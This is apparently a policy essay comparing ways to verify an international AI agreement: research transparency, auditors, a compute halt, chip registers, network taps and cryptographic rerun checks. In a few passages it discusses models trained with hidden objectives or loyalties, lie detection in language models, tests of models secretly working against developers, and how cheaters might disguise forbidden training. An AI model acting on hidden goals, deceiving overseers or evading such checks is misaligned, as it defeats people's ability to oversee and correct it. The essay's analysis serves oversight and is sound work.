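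Guards would carry all the high-risk logs, and some of the lower-risk ones, from the inference centers to the research centers, where safety researchers could study them. This is hard to reconcile with Cotra's description of customer data as protected from both researchers and the public. The log of a company designing a new robot, for example, is valuable customer data. Researchers might be able to work with stripped-down logs, or have an AI search them and report only the results, but either method would hide some of what they were looking for. Someone would also have to decide where each tier begins. A vaccine company's work on a virus could fall into the high tier, while a hospital's work on the same virus counted as ordinary medicine.

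These rules seem negotiable. In the discussion of *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a defender of Plan A responded to worries about surveillance by saying the plan would still work with zero data retention for a much larger share of inference, and without its ban on open weights (models whose weights anyone can download). That is plausible for the deal between the two governments, because inspectors checking that a data center isn't training a forbidden model need to know which model is running, but often don't need to know what people ask it. Logs of what people ask matter more for catching misuse and for safety research.

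### Filtered transparency

Under filtered transparency, the researchers work inside the boundary with the chips. American and Chinese auditors work there too, with enough access to check compliance and judge whether the research is safe. Information can enter freely. Finished weights go out to the inference data centers over a fast link, as under total research transparency. Apart from the weights, only people and reports that both sides have approved may leave.

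Under "filtered transparency", reports would cover, for example, models' current abilities and any design features that matter for safety, and governments could publish redacted versions. Depending on how much was redacted, the result could range from something close to total research transparency to something close to algorithmic security. Negotiators would therefore need to agree on what to redact, because agreeing on filtered transparency alone would settle very little.

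The rule that both sides must approve a report also lets each government block unfavorable findings from being published. If Chinese auditors found an American company training a model beyond the capability ceiling, American officials could refuse to approve the report, and the public would hear nothing. The Chinese government would still find out, because its auditors could go home and explain what they had seen. The auditors' freedom to leave is therefore an important part of verification for the two governments.

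The main leak is through people who regularly enter and leave the site. Plan A expects them to tell their governments about most of the algorithms. A search at the gate cannot find a method that someone has memorized, and a rule that let auditors report cheating but not methods would be very hard to enforce.

Safety cases would be harder for outsiders to check. They would see only the conclusion and the unredacted parts of the argument, and would have to rely on a fairly small group with full access to find every bad assumption. METR's small team had the same difficulty with its Frontier Risk Report. The embedded evaluators that companies have promised to admit are the closest thing to these auditors today. But those evaluators need the company's permission, whereas a company could not turn away auditors who represented two governments under an agreement.

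### Algorithmic security

Algorithmic security goes further by requiring researchers and auditors to live on a sealed site, where they can neither leave nor send information out. Even approved reports are too risky, because someone could hide other information in them. Finished weights still go to the inference data centers, so the public can use each new model. But outsiders learn almost nothing about how the researchers made it.

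Governments therefore have to trust their auditors on the site. A government could not ask its auditors why they had accepted a training run, show their reasoning to other experts, or tell whether somebody had deceived or threatened them. The paper concedes that outsiders would have no meaningful oversight, yet still counts this option as verification without trust. That is true only in a narrow sense, because each government has to trust its own people completely instead of the other side's. An agreement might let auditors send out a plain yes or no at fixed times. This would let them raise an alarm, though nobody outside could judge whether it was justified.

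Staffing such a site would be difficult too. A new method is worth protecting until others discover it, so researchers might have to stay for years. New auditors could replace tired ones, but those replaced could not go home. Many of the best researchers would surely refuse to work under these conditions.

In exchange, governments would get the best available chance of keeping new methods secret while research continued. The authors ask whether each option would protect algorithms to "security level 5", a standard that should hold even against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. For this option they answer only "maybe", and they admit that they aren't security experts. They guess, very roughly, that 14 percent of algorithmic progress would still leak, compared with 47 percent under filtered transparency and 67 percent under total research transparency. Some leakage seems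 unavoidable even with a perfect seal, because running a model at an inference center requires knowing its architecture.

### A halt to large-scale research

The fourth option is to ban AI research that needs large amounts of compute. If nobody is discovering new methods on big clusters, governments don't have to decide who may see those methods. According to Plan A, declarations of chips and physical inspections could enforce the ban without giving inspectors digital access to the clusters. In its scenario, the two countries halt this research for about six months in 2029. A longer halt is part of Plan S, the alternative to Plan A.

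Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose technical governance team wants to postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely. The draft, published that November, sets out the terms of a long halt in the form of a treaty, with a commentary on each article. The United States and China would lead a coalition of states, and either country could veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the inspections.

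#### Limits on training

The draft sets limits by the number of operations (FLOP) used in training.

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, it bans training a new model.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs approval before it starts, and inspectors can monitor the run.
- Below 10²² FLOP, anyone may train without asking.
- For models that already exist, it bans further training of more than 10²³ FLOP.

The draft would prohibit training runs a hundred times smaller than the 10²⁶ FLOP at which state laws in California, New York and Illinois begin to require paperwork. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train and would have been illegal under the draft. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses. Like Belfield, they treat compute as a stand-in for dangerous capabilities. The technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving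 cars and medical technology.

The separate limit for existing models deals with weights that are already public. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and anyone could download many of them. Scher and colleagues think governments can stop large modifications to these models, but not their use. Another participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A* worried that newly published techniques could make open models dangerously capable. A limit on further training would reduce that risk, though a sufficiently efficient technique could stay under the limit.

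#### Limits on chips

Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared facility and hand over a register of the chips' locations, quantities and, where available, serial numbers. It would have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would count as working ones until officials had certified their destruction. A set of 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would come near the limit.

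Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips to match the limits on training. At the low numerical precision that suits fast training, and with the chips doing useful work half the time, such a cluster performs about 1.6×10¹⁶ operations a second:

10²² operations ÷ 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second ≈ 7.3 days

10²⁴ operations ÷ 1.6×10¹⁶ operations per second ≈ 2 years

An undeclared cluster just below the limit could therefore reach the monitored range in a week but would need two years to complete a prohibited run. However, inspectors would struggle to find clusters this small. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100-equivalents are hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find sites with 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. To find small clusters, the draft relies on sales records, domestic police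 and whistleblowers.

#### Limits on research

Scher and colleagues would also restrict research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. They acknowledge that this is "normally a bad idea", but they don't believe limits on compute would last without it. By one historical estimate, the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. The ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is 100 times the level at which monitoring begins. At that rate, better methods would make up that difference in a little over four years. A week of unmonitored training on 16 chips could then produce a model that would require a prohibited run today.

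Progress can also come in jumps. According to the same research, the Transformer reduced the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, so a single idea brought nearly two years' worth of average progress. A completely different approach to AI might reduce the number of chips needed much further.

Restrictions on research have to target people as well as machines. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to the research they would restrict. Governments would check on these people through interviews, intelligence work and whistleblower programs. The technical body would also keep a list of approved training techniques, and training runs above 10²² FLOP could use only those. If inspectors found an unfamiliar method in the code, that would be evidence of forbidden research.

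#### How much inspectors would see

This draft shows that a halt can require considerable transparency. Before a monitored run starts, the developer must give the technical body access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must be present at the site, and both must approve the run in writing. They would see more of the training data than the public would under total research transparency, which keeps some datasets in a database that no human can read. Inspectors could not take away data or storage devices. They could remember what they read, but there should be few new methods to learn because the run would use only approved techniques.

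Inspectors would also need to see how the declared chips were being used, since the draft lets people go on running existing models. If inspectors couldn't tell inference from forbidden training, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Plan A is therefore right that a halt can work without digital access, but only if the halt is very strict and the large clusters stand idle. A halt that allows everyday AI services and medium-sized training runs needs inspectors who can examine what the chips are running.

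A halt also needs a policy on new chips. According to a participant in the discussion of *AI 2040 Plan A*, Plan S lets chip factories keep growing slowly under regulation. The participant called this a mistake, because the world would then have far more compute whenever the halt ended. The more cautious MIRI draft lets the two governments limit the total number of AI chips made each year, so that no country can build up a stockpile and then leave the agreement.

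Scher and colleagues acknowledge that under their draft agreement the world would give up benefits from better AI, the United States would lose its technological lead, and inspections might reveal sensitive information. They also acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist. There is some public support, since tens of thousands of people signed a statement in late 2025 calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. Their 2026 conference paper presents the draft as an example of what that prohibition could look like. They propose building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures between countries.

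### The four options compared

The last row of the table uses the MIRI draft as its example of a halt.

| Option | Who sees the research | What stays secret | Is new frontier training allowed? | Can the public examine safety cases? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone, almost at once | Weights, much of the training data, some settings, customers' data | Yes, under a capability ceiling | Yes, and it can run its own experiments |
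| Filtered transparency | Researchers and American and Chinese auditors on the site; everyone else gets approved reports | Weights, data, and whatever methods the reports and departing staff don't reveal | Yes, under a capability ceiling | Only as far as the redactions allow |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who stay on the site | Weights, data and nearly all new methods | Yes, under a capability ceiling | No |
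| Halt | Inspectors, who see the code and data of permitted medium-sized runs | The code and data of those runs | No, nothing above 10²⁴ FLOP without an exception | There are no new frontier models to make a case for |

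## What would public access add to checks by official auditors?

Filtered transparency would already let American and Chinese auditors into the research sites, so the case for publishing the research depends on what everyone else would add. The fairest comparison is with a large, competent team of auditors who can demand any record and run their own tests. Today's assessors have far less power. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that most outside assessments still rely on public information, and that developers can influence the timing, scope and publication of the rest. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control in early October 2026 over what embedded evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over full reports. A legal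 mandate could settle such disputes without opening the research to the public.

Plan A recommends publication mainly to help governments and companies make better decisions, and secondarily to make power harder to abuse.

### Better advice for regulators

Under Plan A, regulators would have to decide when to raise the capability ceiling and which new algorithms to ban. The argument for letting the public see the evidence runs roughly as follows:

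1. Good decisions depend on the latest technical evidence.
2. If that evidence is secret, the only experts who have seen it work for the companies under regulation.
3. Those experts have a large stake in the outcome.
4. So regulators will get biased advice unless outsiders can see the evidence too.

The second premise is close to true today. Hatheway (2026) writes in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them, and that nearly 70 percent of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector. Official auditors would end the companies' monopoly on the evidence, but governments would have to recruit them from the same small pool.

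Governments could also show the evidence to academics and rival companies without publishing it. A rival has good reason to point out a competitor's recklessness. Plan A agrees that this would help, but objects that governments would choose the experts and that AI companies share a bias against industry-wide regulation. Including enough academics would reduce the effect of that bias. Only publication would bring in critics whom officials hadn't thought of or preferred not to invite.

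METR's work at Anthropic suggests that outside critics could be useful even when the auditor is good. From August 12 to October 29, 2026, METR examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), it had access to training and compute data, results from unreleased models and interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times.

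Readers can't properly check the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The assessment discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but finds it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold.

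Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and might show others how to go faster. Government auditors could report such details to their own officials whether or not Anthropic agreed. But the evidence would be just as ambiguous, and a wider group of experts might interpret it better.

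Plan A also aims to let courts tell a reasonable regulator from one punishing companies it dislikes. Judges can often examine confidential evidence in private, so publication would probably matter most before a case begins, when someone has to discover grounds for a challenge.

In the scenario's example of public scrutiny, a Chinese company gets promising results in continual learning in 2031. Continual learning would let a model learn new skills on the job, which would undermine safety cases that depend on studying the model before release. Companies and nonprofits around the world quickly notice, American regulators object, and the two presidents eventually agree to a ban. American auditors on site would presumably have noticed the results too, so publication mainly adds the wider debate. In a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, the blogger 1a3orn supports broad public knowledge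 of how companies train AI, but complains that the plan has no procedure for turning an international dispute into a decision.

Public attention may also be limited or partisan. Limited attention could still be useful, since a few dozen capable outsiders might be enough to find a serious error. Partisanship is a bigger problem, because officials can more easily dismiss a good criticism when it arrives with many bad ones. Plan A describes possible failures in which the monitoring works but regulators defer too much to companies, or decision-makers underestimate the risks in a safety case because they want to succeed. Publishing the evidence wouldn't force these people to act on it.

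Séb Krier, who works on AI policy at Google DeepMind, doubts that the Chinese state would let people see what its regulators are doing and why. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* says that under Plan A, anyone could inspect the evidence behind a ban and check the regulators' work. It responds to his point about China by explaining why the Chinese government might want a deal, but does not address his doubt about openness.

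### Risks that nobody has thought of

Ajeya Cotra's argument in Planned Obsolescence starts from the premise that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend, is immature. If nobody yet knows which facts will matter, an assessor who must request specific facts in advance will miss some important ones. METR had this problem with the questionnaire for its Frontier Risk Report. With total research transparency, outsiders could follow up anything that looked odd and discuss it with anyone from the first day.

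A strong official auditor would solve much of this. The investigation of the attack on Hugging Face shows how restricted outside investigators can be without legal powers. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) says that three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on seven questions agreed in advance, and couldn't query the main model involved. Reuters reports that the visit was originally planned to last two days, and that the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps. Auditors with the right to demand records and stay as long as necessary would face none of these limits.

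Some companies have started to loosen their terms voluntarily. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes agreements that OpenAI signed with four outside groups in November 2026. METR may set its own priorities and design its own experiments, but its first assessment covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman promised.

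Public access could add ideas that official auditors would miss even with unlimited access. This part of Cotra's argument holds up, because people outside METR raised considerations that its small team had missed. A variety of tests may be especially valuable while evaluation methods are so weak. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research said it is difficult to learn much from test results about how a model behaves in other settings. If existing tests are unreliable, another team's unusual test may be more useful than carefully repeating an old one.

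More people can't always make up for less access, though. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied how much of a target model's internal workings each auditor could see, how many queries it could make and how large it was. They then measured its performance on three tasks:

- The auditors estimated how differently simple classifiers treated two groups of people, using 1,650 classifiers built for the experiment. More queries and larger auditors mattered more here than deeper access.
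- They tried to detect whether a developer had replaced a classifier's real answer with its answer to a different input. Access was decisive.
- They tried to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to the first hidden layer was crucial, while more queries and larger auditors helped modestly. With unfamiliar types of lie, deeper access did not always help, but larger auditors continued to do better.

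These audits were simulated, and better methods might do more with the same resources. Still, the results suggest that many people with ordinary access can do useful statistical testing, while a few people with deep access would do better against a developer who manipulates the evidence. Total research transparency is meant to give the public both kinds of access.

The volume of records would make it hard to find anything in them. One campus could send out 29 million pages a day, and reading them all would take about 96,000 people at 300 pages each. Plan A expects the public to search the records with AI models, which makes the job feasible but means relying on systems much like the ones under examination. Outsiders could compare reports from different companies' models, though several models might share the same blind spot. Plan A doesn't include this problem in its list of downsides.

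Publication also doesn't guarantee that anyone will look in the right place. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, was in publicly available code for about two years before Google and the Finnish company Codenomicon independently found it in 2014. Frontier AI research would probably attract many more readers than OpenSSL's code did, but they would also have far more to read.

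### More people working on alignment

Only a small fraction of people with the skills for alignment research can now work with the newest models and evidence. The rest are at universities, nonprofits and companies behind the frontier. Plan A argues that the field would advance faster if all these people could experiment on the newest models and read about everyone else's experiments. Auditors are a poor substitute for them because an auditor's job is to judge research rather than contribute to it.

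Governments could get part of the benefit of public access by letting approved researchers study frontier models without publishing the training methods. But whoever approved the researchers would influence what they studied. Hatheway observes that academics already rely on corporate partnerships for compute, which affects the questions they ask. A public right to buy time on research chips would remove the need for a company's approval.

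Plan A raises one objection to its own proposal. A company that can't keep any result private may avoid studies that could make it look bad, such as tests of whether its models misbehave. Plan A calls this "safety theater". Under filtered transparency, only auditors and perhaps other companies would see the results, so companies would have less reason to avoid the tests. Plan A lists this as a real downside and offers no reply, though its proposal contains a partial remedy, since outsiders could run the embarrassing tests themselves. Confidential audits have a similar weakness. METR and Redwood Research told Reuters that the risk of deterring companies from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had influenced their judgment calls when they wrote and redacted the Hugging Face report.

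Medicine provides some evidence about what happens when researchers have to commit publicly before they know their results. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all supported by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) showed a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers registered trials in a public database, 2 (8 percent) did.

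Registration makes it harder to switch to a more flattering outcome after seeing the data, which probably explains some of the drop. But other things also changed. Better standard treatment, for example, may have made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit. The comparison gives critics of AI companies a reason to demand test plans in advance and publication of every result. It is much weaker evidence about safety theater, because a public institute has less to lose from a disappointing trial than a company has from a misbehaving model.

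Publishing everything could also help people misuse models. If a safety researcher found a prompt that reliably defeated a model's refusals, attackers could read it before the company had fixed the problem. An auditor could report the flaw privately. Software security researchers often delay publication for this reason, and the public would lose little from a short delay in publishing working attacks. Plan A doesn't discuss this case when it lists the downsides. Its main answer on dangerous algorithms is that governments should prevent companies from developing them.

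### Harder cheating

A company that wants to run a forbidden training job on declared chips has to disguise the job in its logs, which is easier if it knows what inspectors will check. Plan A argues that a company might well outwit a small, overworked team of government auditors, but could not predict all the analyses that the public might run.

Cotra thinks public access would also make vague rules easier to enforce. For example, many AI companies say they intend not to put "too much training pressure" on their models' written reasoning, but it's hard to define "too much" in advance. If rival researchers could watch the training, they could point out when a company violated the spirit of the rule, even without a definition that covered every case.

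Official auditors could come closer to matching this benefit than any other claimed for publication. Each government would have a strong motive to catch the other cheating, and its auditors could choose some checks at random so that companies couldn't prepare for them. Governments could also hire more auditors. Public analysis would add most where neither government wanted to look closely, perhaps because each had a favored company pushing against the same rule. But it would detect nothing at a secret site, because the site wouldn't publish logs.

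Public logs would also expose individual researchers. A foreign intelligence service or an online mob could follow one engineer's mistakes from day to day. The paper's list of downsides omits this risk. Auditors could examine the same records without making them public. Replacing names with codes would help a little, although colleagues could probably still recognize each other's work.

### Hidden loyalties and concentrated power

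Whoever trains a model can train it to favor a company, a party or a government without telling its users. Plan A argues that a public record of training would leave evidence of this for others to find. Ordinary testing may miss a hidden objective. In an experiment that Goyal and colleagues cite, a team with a model's weights and training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

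Auditors from two rival governments would be a good check on a model that secretly served one of those governments. They would be less reliable if both governments tolerated a model's bias or were too busy to notice it. In the paper's example, American companies share a political bias with the American government, and Chinese auditors might not care about it. The paper concedes that even full publication would fail if the two governments colluded to keep secrets from everyone else.

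Their proposal also has a gap that they don't mention in this argument. A developer could hide a loyalty in the training data that no human is allowed to read. Outsiders might be able to ask an AI to search that data, but they would have to trust the result. An auditor who could read all the training data might be more useful for finding a hidden loyalty than a public that saw everything else.

Publishing the leader's algorithms would help other companies and countries catch up. Auditors can't do this because they have to keep what they learn confidential. Plan A predicts that publication would lead to more competition and a wider choice of models, so that people whose government used AI for propaganda could perhaps turn to a foreign model. Boaz Barak of OpenAI, quoted in Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, doesn't agree with the whole plan but particularly likes its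 push to share information and distribute AI more widely.

Sharing algorithms would not change differences in hardware. Krier makes a similar objection in the exchange quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*. He cites the research group Epoch AI for the claim that algorithmic improvements have become relatively less important since compute scaling accelerated around 2018.

Krier also fears that the plan would give governments the tools for repression. The authors reply that the US government can already see into data centers and force companies to cooperate. They say that monitoring under Plan A would spread power by letting the public and foreign governments see what only the US government can see now. That is a reasonable defense of publishing research, but a much weaker answer to concerns about the privacy of people who use the models.

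Daniel Kokotajlo told Rodriguez and Cox that customers' conversations should stay private even though research should be public. 1a3orn doubts that Plan A, the AI Futures Project's proposal, would achieve this, because it would give governments physical access to nearly all inference. According to his critique, guaranteed zero data retention would be available on at most 100,000 H100-equivalents worldwide, while up to 100 billion would have no such protection. One of the plan's authors replied that surveillance would be even worse under every alternative in the scenario except a halt, partly because the public would know less about how companies train AI and how governments regulate it. But users still couldn't learn from a complete public record of training whether an official had read their conversations.

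## Can compute use be verified without revealing AI research?

Publishing a company's research records doesn't show that they are complete. The company could release every line of code from its official projects while also using its chips for work it never logged. To rule this out, inspectors have to check the chips directly, and a close enough check may reveal secrets unrelated to the agreement. Inspectors can count chips without learning much about the research, but confirming which algorithm the chips are running could reveal the algorithm.

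### The transparency–security trade-off

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the main reason governments seldom agree to limit their weapons is that verifying compliance can reveal military secrets. A government can prove its compliance by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating doesn't explain why agreements are rare. But inspectors who check a base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. A lasting deal must make cheating likely enough to be detected without giving the inspecting side too large a military advantage. Sometimes no amount of inspection meets both conditions.

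In their model, one state may arm in secret and a rival may respond with war or an arms race. Without inspections, a deal is possible only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is what the first state can expect to gain by cheating for one period. λ is the chance that a period of secret work produces new weapons. G is how much better off the state would be with those weapons than if the rival caught and punished it. k is the cost of the work, and δ is how much a state values the next period compared with this one. The left side is what the state can expect to lose. S is the largest reward the rival can offer for compliance, which the state loses if it is caught, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that hasn't yet succeeded.

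The expression in square brackets is the total chance of getting caught in each period. It includes λ because, in the model, the rival sees new weapons as soon as they exist. If λ is 0.1 and τ is 0.2, the total is 0.28. Inspections that raised τ to 0.8 would raise the total to 0.82, but they might also improve the rival's prospects in a war. AI could be harder to police than this suggests, since a government that secretly trained a powerful AI system might also keep its use secret. Success would then not reveal the cheating, and the chance of getting caught without inspections would fall from 0.28 to about 0.2.

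Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three very different cases. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it feared that the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it was hiding weapons. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that would have exposed its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it wanted to be sure Germany stayed weaker. The most successful agreement of that period covered only the building of large warships, which spies could monitor without anyone's permission. Most Cold War agreements were also limited to weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

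Harack, Trager and colleagues apply the same reasoning to AI in *Verification for International AI Governance*. The trade-off is worse when the information is sensitive and when a check reveals a lot that is irrelevant to the agreement. It is milder if the other side's spies already know most of the information, and it would disappear if a check revealed only compliance. They conclude that spying and satellites alone can't verify rules on AI development, because they don't reliably show what a rival's data centers are computing. Unlike with warships, governments would therefore need each other's cooperation to verify compliance.

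Chips also have both military and civilian uses. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) describe the general dilemma: governments want to limit costly military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Checks on a commercial AI data center might reveal trade secrets, and checks on a military one might reveal targets to an enemy. Harack and colleagues suggest, as an idea for further research, that armed forces could keep chips in monitored containers and move them to undisclosed places.

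### Where are the chips?

The least intrusive check is a register of chips, like the one in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, which doesn't require anyone to see code or data. Inspectors visit the declared sites, count the chips, and install cameras to make sure none leave unannounced. Factories report each new chip, and owners report every sale, move or disposal, so inspectors can follow a random sample of chips from production to destruction.

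*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) says inspections of this kind could begin immediately if governments allowed them. It favors tracking chips over searching for secret data centers, which may be hard to find, especially since several small sites may be able to train a model together.

Servers in known places could also check a chip's location by sending it messages and timing the replies. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds must be less than 300 kilometers away. Using several servers can narrow down the area. The owner would reveal only a rough location and wouldn't have to admit inspectors. But the chip has to sign its replies with a secret key, and anyone who extracted the key could send replies from somewhere else. Scher and Thiergart think chips probably need better security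 before governments can rely on this.

Satellite images give some information about data centers without the owner's help. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* explains that images at 50-centimeter resolution can show the main halls, electrical substations, rows of backup generators and large cooling fans. A series of images shows how fast construction is progressing. In the paper's two case studies, a site in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's Colossus in Memphis, the images didn't always match what the companies had announced.

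Satellites cannot see the chips inside, however, and the report concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts. If each chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including cooling, a site with 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts and be easy to spot. One with 5,000 chips would draw 7 megawatts and might fit in an ordinary industrial building. Satellite images therefore work well for checking large declared sites but poorly for finding small undeclared ones.

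### Are the chips training or only running models?

In most large training runs, thousands of chips repeatedly exchange corrections to the model's weights. A chip answering users' questions mostly receives and sends text. Inspectors may therefore be able to tell training from inference by measuring the traffic between chips, without reading the code.

Inspectors could check declared work with network taps, devices that copy a sample of the data passing through a cable. Trusted computers would compare the sample with the traffic that the declared work should produce. Scher and Thiergart also describe a way to make large training runs impractical. Engineers would divide the chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and a very slow connection to the outside. Sending a trillion corrections to the model, at two bytes each, would take more than five hours over a link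 of 100 megabytes a second, and a training run needs many such exchanges. The limit would need a generous safety margin because there are ways to exchange less data. But Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably build it with minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would never have to see the code.

Such a limit doesn't prevent small training runs. If each chip does 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, a group of 128 does about 1.3×10²³ operations in 30 days. That is below the 10²⁴ at which the draft treaty bans new models, but more than ten times the level at which it requires approval. Reinforcement learning also blurs the distinction between training a model and running one, since much of it consists of running a model on practice tasks.

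Electricity meters are even less intrusive than network taps. Chips that compute together and then pause to exchange data can produce a regular pattern in their power use. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) think such readings may distinguish AI development from deployment. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, had not yet been peer reviewed. But the readings are too coarse to tell one kind of development from another. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings would reliably identify training if a government was trying to disguise it. Temporary access to the code would help, because inspectors could then measure the power patterns of known jobs on the same machines.

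### Which code, data and model are they running?

An inspector could answer this by reading everything, but would then know the company's methods. The alternative is to keep sealed records of the work and recompute parts of them on hardware that both sides trust. The proposals by Harack and colleagues and by Baker and colleagues fit together roughly as follows:

1. As the work runs, the chip or a device on the network turns the code, data and weights into short strings of characters, called cryptographic commitments. A string doesn't reveal the files, but nobody can feasibly find different files that produce the same string.
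2. The operator gives the strings to the inspectors, which fixes its account of the work.
3. The inspectors choose some stretches of work at random.
4. The operator sends the files for those stretches to a small, neutral data center that both governments have inspected and help to guard.
5. Computers there check that the files match the strings, rerun the work and compare the results. They can also test whether the code and model comply with the agreement.
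6. Only a short verdict leaves the building.

An inspection's verdict could be a single pass or fail. A thousand such verdicts contain at most 1,000 bits, or 125 bytes, so an inspector couldn't use them to smuggle out a model of several terabytes. Inspectors can also keep the content of their tests secret, which makes it harder for an operator to prepare a model for the questions.

Two chips can get slightly different results from the same calculation because they round numbers differently or add them in a different order. It is still difficult to design a rerun test that allows for these differences without accepting false records. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to produce records that pass a rerun for work that never took place, so inspectors also need tests for fabricated code and data. Inspectors may need the same type of chip as the operator, even if they don't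 trust its manufacturer.

Another approach uses confidential computing, a feature some AI chips already have. It lets several parties submit encrypted data to a program they have all examined, then signs the result to confirm that this program produced it. Baker and colleagues report that the UK's AI Security Institute has piloted it with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy tools, to run confidential safety tests. Confidential computing could confirm which model an inference data center was running without giving inspectors the weights.

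Automated checks work best for precise rules. A computer can confirm that a training run stayed below a certain number of operations, or that a model passed an agreed test, but it can't easily judge whether a safety argument is convincing. Human experts could question the results and ask for more tests, but they would learn more about the research, and any answer they received could leak.

### Six layers of verification

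Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims: that the operator did the work it declared, that this work followed the rules, that the declared clusters did no other large-scale work, and that no large undeclared clusters exist. A cheat will choose the violation least likely to be caught, so if inspectors have a 95 percent chance of catching a violation of any of the first three claims but only a 30 percent chance of finding hidden clusters, the overall chance of catching a cheat is about 30 percent.

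The paper describes six layers of verification, each of which could in principle check all four claims. Using two or more would provide backup if one failed.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Cost or main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features on the chip | The chip records and signs what it runs | Some chips have the features, but attackers can probably defeat them | Insecure chips may need replacement; 4 million H100s would cost $120 billion |
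| Network taps | Separate devices sample the data moving between chips | Simpler versions could fit existing chips; the strongest need redesigned network hardware | Possibly one device per chip, so millions in all |
| Power and other physical sensors | Sensors estimate the total work; trusted chips rerun parts of what the operator declared | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain | Many sensors, and probably separate trusted clusters |
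| Whistleblower programs | Staff report violations in confidence | Nearly ready, with many precedents | Relatively cheap, but depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Simple, with precedents | Relatively cheap, but depends on how well people can lie |
| National intelligence | Governments use spies, intercepted signals and cyber operations | Governments already do this | More adversarial, and other countries can't easily check the findings |

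The methods that depend on people are the easiest to start. They also make the technical layers harder to defeat, because tampering with chips or sensors takes staff who might talk. Large AI projects have involved many people. GPT-4 had 287 listed contributors, and Google's Gemini had 1,254. But a government could involve only a few trusted people in a violation, and it will need even fewer as AI systems take over more of the research. It would still need people to build and maintain the data centers.

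Harack and colleagues say separate devices might take as little as several months of focused work to design, build and deploy, while new chip features would take several years. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could probably design and test one type of secure device in less than two years and then attach it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that both kinds of technology could be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress.

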